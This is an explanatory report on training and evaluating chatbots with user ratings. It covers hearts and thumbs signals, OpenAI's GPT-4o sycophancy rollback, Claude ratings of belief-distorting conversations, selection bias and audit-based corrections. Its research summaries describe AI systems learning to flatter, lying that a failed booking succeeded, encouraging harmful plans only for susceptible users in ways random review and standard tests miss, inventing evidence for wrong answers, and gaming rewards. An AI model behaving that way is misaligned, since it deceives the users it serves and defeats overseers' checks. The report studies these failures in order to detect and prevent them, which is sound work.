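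The correlation of 0.95 shows that the reward model could predict hearts, not that answers with more hearts were better. Han and colleagues found the reward model poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

The researchers also measured the correlation before they trained anything on hearts, so it could have broken down afterward. The reward model's scores suggest that it more or less held. The average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18 percent in the moderate version and 33 percent in the aggressive one. Both figures are within the margins of error for the live results (about 1 to 19 percent and 19 to 37 percent, respectively).

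Han and colleagues generally found a positive correlation between hearts and helpfulness, yet training for more hearts made the chatbot less helpful. Goodhart's law predicts this result, but it could also have occurred because training improves helpfulness less when a developer puts more weight on hearts, even if hearts do no harm in themselves.

Han and colleagues name trust as one of the signals to try next. Even if a reward model predicted trust ratings as well as this one predicted hearts, the developer would still need to find out whether more trusted answers were more accurate.

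### Simulated users who reward bad advice

An earlier experiment suggests that averages over all users can hide much worse behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The main model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations.

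In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error themselves, and they gave worse feedback when the assistant admitted it. After training, the assistant often claimed the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, users asked for support with harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage them.

Most real users would not reward that kind of encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2 percent. The assistant still learned to recognize those users from hints about their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An overseer who read 30 random conversations would have a 55 percent chance of missing every susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference from the original model.

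Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data, but it improved scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, though, the assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips.

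Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users are exploitable. It shows that a small minority of such users can be enough for training on approval to produce harmful behavior. Asking users whether they trust the assistant might not help, because someone who welcomes bad advice may well say that she trusts the assistant. Some harm appears only after a user has rated the answer, which is one argument for asking again later.

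### Convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes errors harder to spot. Paid raters judged whether answers were correct. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to check each computer program. For the questions about texts, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar questions and the other on data from a public website where users choose between two chatbots' answers.

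| | Texts, judgments on similar questions | Texts, public votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the answers. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that raters wrote.

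A later review of the code casts doubt on how much of this would happen in normal training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the setup. The training software cut the texts so short that, in about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the model did not have enough information to find the right answer. The reward model was not given the text, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

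When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training (guessing would give 50 percent). They fixed only the version that used public votes and did not repeat the tests with human raters. They also found that the software had cut short about a third of the programming problems, but did not rerun that part.

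The original figures are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. But a user who can't check an answer is much like a reward model that has no access to the text, and training on that user's approval would also favor whatever sounds right. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute this risk, and they note that training on user feedback, rather than paid raters' judgments, has already produced misleading behavior in real products.

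### Later tests in products

In a later Meta paper, *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained reward models on several user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether people kept chatting, and concluded that these were unsuitable as direct rewards.

One reason was that people tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. Nie and colleagues liken the result to the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Users also seldom rewarded clarifying questions but did reward the full answers that followed, so the reward model favored long answers over questions. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed before the latest answer. It could score well by recognizing the type of conversation instead of judging the reply.

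The project's main reward, which came from trained annotators, also failed in one version. In version 12, a reward model trained on annotated user conversations preferred the new answers to the old ones 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. A reward model trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7 percent of the time. When the version went live, engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent. The team now treats it as a warning sign when the model used as the reward gives a win rate above 65 percent.

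Some of the chatbot's unwanted behavior came from sources other than the reward model. The team hid all emojis from the reward model when it scored answers, yet the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation. A developer who found more emojis or flattery after training on ratings could wrongly attribute the whole increase to the ratings.

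Meta still uses predictions of whether users will give a thumbs up or keep chatting to help rank candidate answers, and the top-ranked answers become training examples. This is the same selection process as in the example with 16 answers, so it can still favor biased answers. But the annotators' scores count for more, and the system can learn only from answers that some version of the model has already produced.

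In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested approval that users express in words, using Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, Ash. In simulated conversations, they picked whichever of four replies was most likely to make the user agree with the chatbot. This raised the predicted chance of the user returning by 1.5 percentage points, almost as much as a mix of 26 signals did.

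Users also showed fewer signs of distress, but their messages became 2.4 words shorter on average. The researchers conclude that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. On a dashboard, the increases in agreement and returning users and the drop in distress would all have looked like success.

The researchers avoided that problem when they used the mix of signals to choose among replies, but training on the same mix was riskier. One method raised the predicted return rate by 7 points while the chatbot's replies became just a repeated filler token. Another more than doubled the length of replies without adding useful content.

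The company chose a version without these faults and tested it on about 6,700 real users, while a similar number used the old version. The share who returned after a week was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version, and its users expressed more insight and positive feelings. The test didn't measure symptoms, so it can't show whether users' mental health improved.

### Sycophancy before preference training

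User approval may not be the main reason that AI systems flatter people. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. Before preference training, models learn to predict text and then to imitate example answers. By the end of the imitation stage, the three models had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training.

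Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, sycophancy stayed the same or fell. This fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which training on a reward amplifies existing behavior, and the direction of the change depends on what the reward favors.

None of the three models was trained on reactions from a live product, so the study can't show how much training on hearts or thumbs ratings would add to sycophancy. It does weaken the idea that dropping user ratings would be enough to prevent sycophancy, because an assistant could still learn it from the example answers it imitates.

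### The developers' case for user signals

Han and colleagues argue that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. When a rater compares two replies to a lonely person, only that person knows which one they would find comforting. User reactions also arrive in large numbers at no extra cost. The argument is strong when applied to tone, where the user's opinion is close to the right standard.

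Han and colleagues also argue that other rewards can limit the damage. When hearts had a weight of 0.1, they increased by 9.7 percent, helpfulness barely fell, and the repeated goodbyes did not appear. The harm became obvious only at 0.3, when hearts counted as much as safety. The researchers recommend also using the reward model to screen new versions before release, provided that developers check helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety too.

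The results support using a small weight, but it didn't prevent every side effect. Safety violations rose about as much at a weight of 0.1 as at 0.3, and follow-up questions fell by about half at both. The other rewards protect only the qualities they measure. The published results for the three versions don't include factual accuracy, so even the moderate version could have become less accurate without the tests revealing it.

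## What user ratings showed and missed in deployed chatbots

Meta's researchers used other rewards to limit the harm from training on hearts. In its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI also combined user approval with other rewards. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

OpenAI has described that update in unusual detail, and Anthropic, Google and Cisco have published evidence from other AI products. This evidence covers thumbs ratings, written comments and complaints, but no trust or clarity questionnaires. The findings about harms that users fail to notice should apply to questionnaires too, because users can't report a harm they haven't noticed. The findings about who responds apply less well, because people are asked to answer surveys but give thumbs ratings unprompted.

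### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But such a signal can identify failures well and still favor flattery among the remaining answers.

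The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer one point more than a flattering one, and user approval gives the flattering answer two points more. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the weights shift to 0.6 and 0.4 and the individual scores stay the same, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

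OpenAI called this an early assessment, a week after the release. It said the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift, but it did not report retraining the model without that data, so how much the data contributed is unknown.

Before the release, OpenAI had checked the new version in several ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
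| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | – | Not part of the release process |

An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Two of the three measures in this test recorded approval, which the update had just trained the model to win, so the result was poor evidence that the answers were better.

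Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four of them said users had preferred a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH validated users too readily and did too much to keep them talking.

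The two accounts differ on how explicit the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some experts among them were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal test results. Either way, OpenAI chose to rely on favorable numbers over the testers' impressions.

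OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

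It isn't clear why people complained so soon about a version that the test group had liked. Users may enjoy a single flattering answer and recognize the pattern only after several, or after seeing other people's examples online. The complaints may also have come from an outspoken minority while most users stayed happy. OpenAI said it had monitored user feedback after the release but did not publish the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so average approval may never have fallen.

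OpenAI's leaders had received an earlier warning in March 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in a wave of emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. These users were delighted and would presumably have given ChatGPT a thumbs up, so someone had to read what they wrote to see a problem.

The rollback restored a version from late March, known as GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG partly because it had improved at math, science and coding.

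### OpenAI's use of feedback since then

OpenAI said in its first report on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller report, it also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, take hands-on testing more seriously and let interested users try some models early. OpenAI also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. That last promise addresses the April decision most directly, since a sycophancy test would catch only the fault the company now knew to look for.

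In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback, but it did not describe the change. It said it was also improving how it measured long-term usefulness, beyond "whether you liked the answer in the moment". It said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

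Return rates would not have exposed the April problem, because HH had done well on those too. People may return to an assistant because it solved their problem or because it always takes their side. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants became more attached to an AI while liking it less. A delayed measure helps only if it distinguishes between people's reasons for returning.

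OpenAI seems to have reduced the flattery in GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025. The *GPT-5 system card* reports significant advances in minimizing sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the model as less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. That October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Correcting sycophancy can therefore look like a decline in quality to a company that judges its product by approval and use.

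### Ratings of distorting conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar conflict in more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 percent of the ratings were thumbs up.

The researchers used another AI model to identify conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might agree with a user that his relatives were conspiring against him, call a user's partner "toxic", or write a breakup message for a user to send word for word. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

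| Kind of distortion | Approval where it was possible | Approval where there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments that weren't the user's own | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions at odds with the user's values | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The difference in the last column makes sense if users mark down only the harm they notice. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks Claude has helped him see the truth. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted regretted it immediately and wrote things like "it wasn't me", so they knew something had gone wrong by the time they rated the conversation.

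However, the low approval for distorted values and actions partly results from the method, because regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to identify these cases. If a user sent a message that damaged a friendship but never connected the damage to the message, the conversation would have counted only as having potential for harm. The result therefore doesn't show that people usually notice when an AI has led them into a bad decision.

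The higher approval for potentially distorting conversations could also be a result of timing. Both approval and the share of such conversations rose over the period, and Sharma and colleagues compared approval of these conversations with the average for the whole period. Suppose 2 percent of conversations were potentially distorting in the first half, when 76 percent of all ratings were favorable, and 5 percent in the second half, when 83 percent were. Even if users rated these conversations like any others, their approval would be 81 percent, against an overall average of 79.5. Timing could therefore produce a gap of a point or two, but not a much larger one.

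The researchers found the same pattern across subjects, so more generous ratings for personal conversations than for technical ones don't fully explain it. They list other limits, including that people chose whether to rate and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less distorting answer. The AI classifier also made mistakes. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but confusing "mild" with "moderate" counts as a success by that standard, and the study's comparison depends on the boundary between those two levels.

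Even if users prefer these conversations, this would barely affect the average score. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. Suppose 5 percent of rated conversations had at least moderate potential for some distortion, and users approved of 85 percent of those and 80 percent of the rest. If Anthropic fixed the first group and its approval fell to 80 percent, overall approval would drop by a quarter of a percentage point, so the safer version would look slightly worse.

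Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) favored such responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw them out, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answers that the model scored highest. Developers had trained this model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more candidates did not substantially change the share of distorting answers.

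This result is better than the thumbs data alone would suggest, but it also means this reward gave no protection. The prompts were extreme, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary use. The AI grader also sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference, and such random errors could hide a modest preference in either direction.

### Who leaves a rating

Very few users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, they rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent, and only 2 percent of conversations had any rating. Users gave heart reactions to Meta's chatbot even less often.

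The Google researchers also used a language model to look for satisfaction or frustration in what developers typed next. This gave a signal for about 8 percent of turns, including turns by people who never clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Seven of those eight percentage points were negative. This may be partly because developers using a coding assistant have to explain what is wrong to get a better answer but can move on when an answer works. The model's labels matched human judgment 75 percent of the time. Nam and colleagues point out that a user can still sound happy with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

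A low response rate does harm mainly when the people who respond are atypical. Cisco researchers Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that respondents tend to be either very pleased or, more often, very displeased. They cite an AI product whose ratings suggested that 34 percent of answers were satisfactory, while their corrected estimate was 83 percent. The corrected figure is a statistical model's estimate from their own earlier publication, so it illustrates how large the error might be but doesn't prove it.

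The direction of the error probably differs between products. *WildFeedback* (2024), a project that turns users' chat comments into training data, also found that people gave feedback more often when dissatisfied. But about four in five ratings of Claude were favorable. That could mean that satisfied users rate more often, or that dissatisfied users do and the ratings understate how much users like Claude.

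A score can also change just because the mix of raters changes. Suppose users approve of 70 percent of an assistant's answers about software and 90 percent of its other answers. If 80 percent of the ratings in January concern software, the overall score is 74 percent. If only 40 percent do in June, the score rises to 82 percent, even though no answer has improved.

The monthly share of thumbs up ratings for Claude rose from 72.8 percent in December 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025, while the share of rated conversations that were about software fell. Anthropic also released better models during this time, so the change in topics may explain all, some or none of the rise.

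An operator can correct for topic by weighting each topic's approval by its share of all conversations, including those that nobody rated:

*corrected score = sum over topics of (share of all conversations × approval among rated answers)*

If software made up 40 percent of all conversations in both January and June, the corrected score in the example would be 82 percent in both months, and the false improvement would disappear.

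Like the IRS's weighting by group, this can't correct for satisfied and dissatisfied people rating at different rates within a topic.

Morandi and Viswanathan tried to correct for users who don't leave ratings by giving their model a rough prior estimate of response rates. In tests on a public dataset with simulated users, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the corrected estimate by 4 to 13. Without the prior estimate, versions of their method were off by 22 to 33 points. They argue that operators can form this estimate from how often users rate and how far thumbs down outnumber thumbs up. But that ratio also depends on how good the product is, so an operator would do better to ask a random sample of the people who didn't rate.

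A satisfaction score can hold steady while satisfaction falls, because dissatisfied users may quit before rating the product. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied, and everyone who stays is equally likely to leave a rating. The score is 80 percent. After a bad update, only 7,000 are satisfied, and 1,250 of the 3,000 dissatisfied users quit before rating it. Of the 8,750 who remain, 7,000 are satisfied, so the score is still 80 percent.

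### Faults that users reported first

Users have also found faults that developers' own tests missed. In August and early September 2025, three technical problems made some of Claude's answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists them as requests sent to the wrong servers, odd characters or broken code in answers, and a system that chose lower-quality responses too often. Internal checks did not catch the problems right away, and Anthropic identified them only after many users had complained. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had found the causes by September 12.

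Anthropic explained that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. A thumbs down can therefore be useful even if the average score is not, because it gives engineers a conversation they can examine.

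Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Purpose | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | March 4 to April 7 | The tool seemed less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | Faster restarts | March 26 to April 10 | A bug deleted it at every turn, making the tool forgetful and repetitive |
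| An instruction to write less | Shorter answers | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product, partly because two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce. The instruction to write less had gone through weeks of testing without a problem. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3 percent drop.

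The first change was different because Anthropic's tests had detected a slight loss of intelligence, along with much shorter waits. Anthropic judged this a good tradeoff, but users, who experienced both the waits and the quality of the code, disagreed. Yet most kept the new default setting even after Anthropic made it easier to change, so their behavior alone would have suggested they were content.

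User complaints were a slow and imprecise signal. Anthropic began looking into them in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. The company says it could find the causes because users sent detailed reports through the tool's feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

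User complaints sometimes have no single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated growing complaints about Codex, its programming tool, although neither employees' experience nor the main product statistics showed a problem. The team improved its feedback form so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware involved, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It found no large fault that would explain a steady decline, but it did find several small ones, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

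The language bug affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. If 80 percent of ratings are normally favorable and every affected user gave a thumbs down, the favorable share would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. Reliably detecting a drop that small would take about 630,000 ratings before the bug and as many after it. But a few users all reporting Korean words in their English answers is enough to start an investigation.

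Some users complained that Codex had become slower, but the team's records showed that response times had improved. The team did find cases where the model kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits, so those users may have accurately described an experience that wasn't typical.

User complaints can also lead developers to a fault that the complaints don't mention. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this prompted a check of the model's verbal habits, and a researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include the word. Its use had risen by 175 percent. OpenAI later traced much of the increase to a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward had favored metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent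 of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, and the habit had spread to responses generated without it.

In most of these cases, users could see that something was wrong, unlike the people whose false beliefs Claude had confirmed. The published cases also make complaints look more reliable than they are, because companies have more reason to write about an investigation that found a fault than about one that found nothing. An operator therefore can't use them to estimate what share of complaints point to a real problem.

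## Tests of ratings combined with audits, delayed judgments and behavior

User complaints can lead engineers to a fault, and random assignment and reverse-worded items can reveal some biases in a survey, but none of these shows what share of all answers are wrong. To find out, an operator needs information beyond the original ratings. It can have experts check some answers, ask users again after they have seen the outcome, record what users do, or run tests with answers it already knows to be right or wrong.

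Most tests of these additions measured satisfaction or trust on a rating scale, and one also measured clarity. No published test appears to have combined an audit with thumbs ratings from a live product, so the findings below about thumbs ratings come mostly from calculation.

### Correcting ratings with a random audit

Suppose users have rated 100,000 answers from a tax assistant, and 80 percent of the ratings are good. The operator picks 400 of these answers at random and asks tax experts to check them:

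| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 232 | 84 | 316 |
| Rated bad | 32 | 52 | 84 |
| Total | 264 | 136 | 400 |

In this sample, users rated 79 percent of the answers good, but only 66 percent were correct, so the ratings were 13 points too high. Users rated 80 percent of all answers good. Subtracting 13 points gives an estimate that 67 percent of all answers were correct.

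This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many cheap predictions from a machine-learning model and a few reliable measurements. User ratings can take the place of the predictions. If a good rating and a correct answer each count as 1, the formula is:

*estimate = average rating of all answers − average of (rating − truth) in the audit*

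The formula works however biased the ratings are, because the audit measures the bias. But the corrected estimate isn't always more precise than the audit's 66 percent alone. In this example, the audit alone has a 95 percent margin of error of 4.6 points, and the corrected estimate has one of 5.1. The ratings are so weakly related to correctness that using them adds more noise than it removes.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the ratings an adjustable weight, λ:

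*estimate = share correct in the audit + λ × (average rating of all answers − average rating in the audit)*

A weight of 1 gives the original 67 percent, and a weight of 0 ignores the ratings. The best weight here is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 66.4 percent and a margin of 4.4 points.

### How much auditing the ratings save

With abundant ratings and the best weight, the gain depends only on *r*, the correlation between ratings and the truth across individual answers:

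*variance with ratings = (1 − r²) × variance of the audit alone*

In the tax example, *r* is 0.3, so the ratings reduce the variance by only about 9 percent. The operator could check 364 answers instead of 400 and get the same precision. If *r* were 0.7, it would need to check only 204.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derived the same rule for comparing two systems and tested the approach on six machine translation datasets, using automatic quality scores in place of the ratings. When both systems handle the same inputs, the difference between their scores needs to track the difference in their quality. A score that correlates well with quality across easy and hard questions can still be useless for choosing between two systems.

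The correlation between user ratings and the truth will vary between products, but one recent result is discouraging. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, studied AI customer service agents for shops and airlines, using simulated customers. They determined whether each task had succeeded mostly through automatic checks, such as whether a database entry had changed as requested. Three people then rated 150 of the conversations. Of those the raters found satisfying, 57.5 percent had failed, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3 percent).

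Ratings of clarity, respect, perceived helpfulness and willingness to return did no better. None had a correlation with success stronger than 0.17 in either direction, which would save an auditor at most about 3 percent of the work. However, the raters were judging other people's conversations, whereas a real customer might notice a few days later that no refund had arrived.

Thumbs ratings would save even less auditing, because most answers don't have one. If users rate 1 percent of answers and *r* is 0.3 among those, the ratings reduce the variance of an estimate for all answers by about 0.09 percent, assuming rated and unrated answers are correct equally often. For most chatbots, then, the estimate's precision would come almost entirely from the audit.

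### Requirements for a useful audit

The operator has to choose answers to audit at random from all the answers it wants to know about. If it checks only rated answers, it learns only about those. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of problem in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. When the chance of a value being checked depended on the value itself, every method they tested gave biased estimates, including using the checked cases alone. A random audit that includes unrated answers avoids this problem. It also provides the outside information that Morandi and Viswanathan's correction for missing ratings had to take from a rough prior estimate.

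Adding ratings to a very small audit can also make the estimate worse than the audit alone, because the operator has to estimate the best weight for the ratings from the same few answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyzes when this happens. By the standard formula for data that follow a bell curve, an audit needs more than about 13 answers to benefit from ratings with a correlation of 0.3, and more than about 100 if the correlation is 0.1. Answers from the same conversation also tend to be right or wrong together, so 400 answers from 50 conversations give the operator less information than 400 from separate conversations. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to answers grouped in this way.

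No formula can correct for mistakes by the auditors. If 67 percent of answers are correct but the experts notice only 80 percent of the wrong ones, the audit will show about 74 percent as correct. Experts who use AI for help may miss more wrong answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favorable attitude to AI.

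An operator can measure its auditors' error rate by planting known errors among the answers they check. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends scoring auditors for false alarms as well as misses, since someone who flags everything will catch every planted error. In its hypothetical example, an organization's auditors detect 91.1 percent of errors with an automated checker but 50.0 percent without it. If the checker fails on the same cases as the audited system, the lower figure may be more realistic.

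### Judgments after the outcome

Some users can judge an answer later even though they couldn't at first. A shopper who believed an assistant's claim about a television may find out the truth when she plugs it in.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train a shopping chatbot. Another language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. For one version of the chatbot, the model playing the customer judged the conversations immediately after deciding whether to buy. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the feature the customer needed.

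The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about features and prices. Participants decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
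|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision had a value of −1 if the person bought a product that lacked the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. An operator that asked for ratings at the end of the conversation would have seen no meaningful difference between a chatbot that lost its customers money and one that helped them.

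Delayed ratings would probably work less well in practice than they did in this study. Participants learned a clear outcome within minutes, but real users may wait months, and by then many won't answer a survey. Good advice can also turn out badly through bad luck, and people may credit an assistant for an improvement that would have happened anyway, as the hobby group in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues suggests. Because the training judgments came from a language model, the study doesn't show how well training on delayed ratings from people would work.

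Simulating the outcome avoids waiting for the real one. It also makes the reward harder to game, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, because a false claim about a television then can't change whether the simulated television has 8K resolution. But this requires a good source of facts about outcomes. A product table lists what a television can do, but there is no comparable source for how a sister will react to someone skipping her wedding.

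Some users never discover the outcome. In Liang and colleagues' study, people who bought nothing got no new information, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a suitable product. The same problem could bias delayed surveys about a public service. Suppose a benefits assistant wrongly tells 100 people that they qualify and another 100 that they don't. The first 100 will find out when the agency rejects their claims, but most of the others will never apply, so they won't find out. A delayed survey would therefore make the assistant look too generous, and training on it would push the assistant toward telling people they don't qualify.

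Delayed ratings also miss harm to people other than the user, and false beliefs that the user still holds months later.

### Checking, correcting and returning

Behavior is cheap to record and doesn't depend on anyone answering a survey, but the same action can have several causes.

Users may check an answer because they distrust it or because they have a lot at stake. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 users, people often verified answers that mattered to them professionally or personally, but usually accepted answers to everyday questions. A rise in checking could therefore mean the assistant has become less reliable, or that people have started using it for more important work.

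A lack of checking is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that when Claude produced a finished product such as a document or code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 less likely to question its reasoning. The data covered nearly 10,000 conversations, according to The Decoder. Polished work may make people less careful, but Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* notes that they may also run the code or show the draft to colleagues, which the chat log wouldn't record.

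A user's correction, such as "I meant the 2024 form", identifies a specific fault. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that models revised with and without such feedback. The revisions that used it fixed the problem significantly more often, but AI judges frequently preferred the version that hadn't fixed it. An operator that replaced its human auditors with an AI judge could therefore miss these improvements.

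Training on corrections has had less consistent results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' feedback improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Users' corrections can also be wrong, and they leave out any errors the users didn't notice.

Return visits can reflect habit, an employer's requirement or dependence as well as usefulness. An operator could learn more by comparing, within the same topic, how often people return after answers that auditors found correct and after answers they found wrong. If people return equally often after both, the return rate is weak evidence of accuracy.

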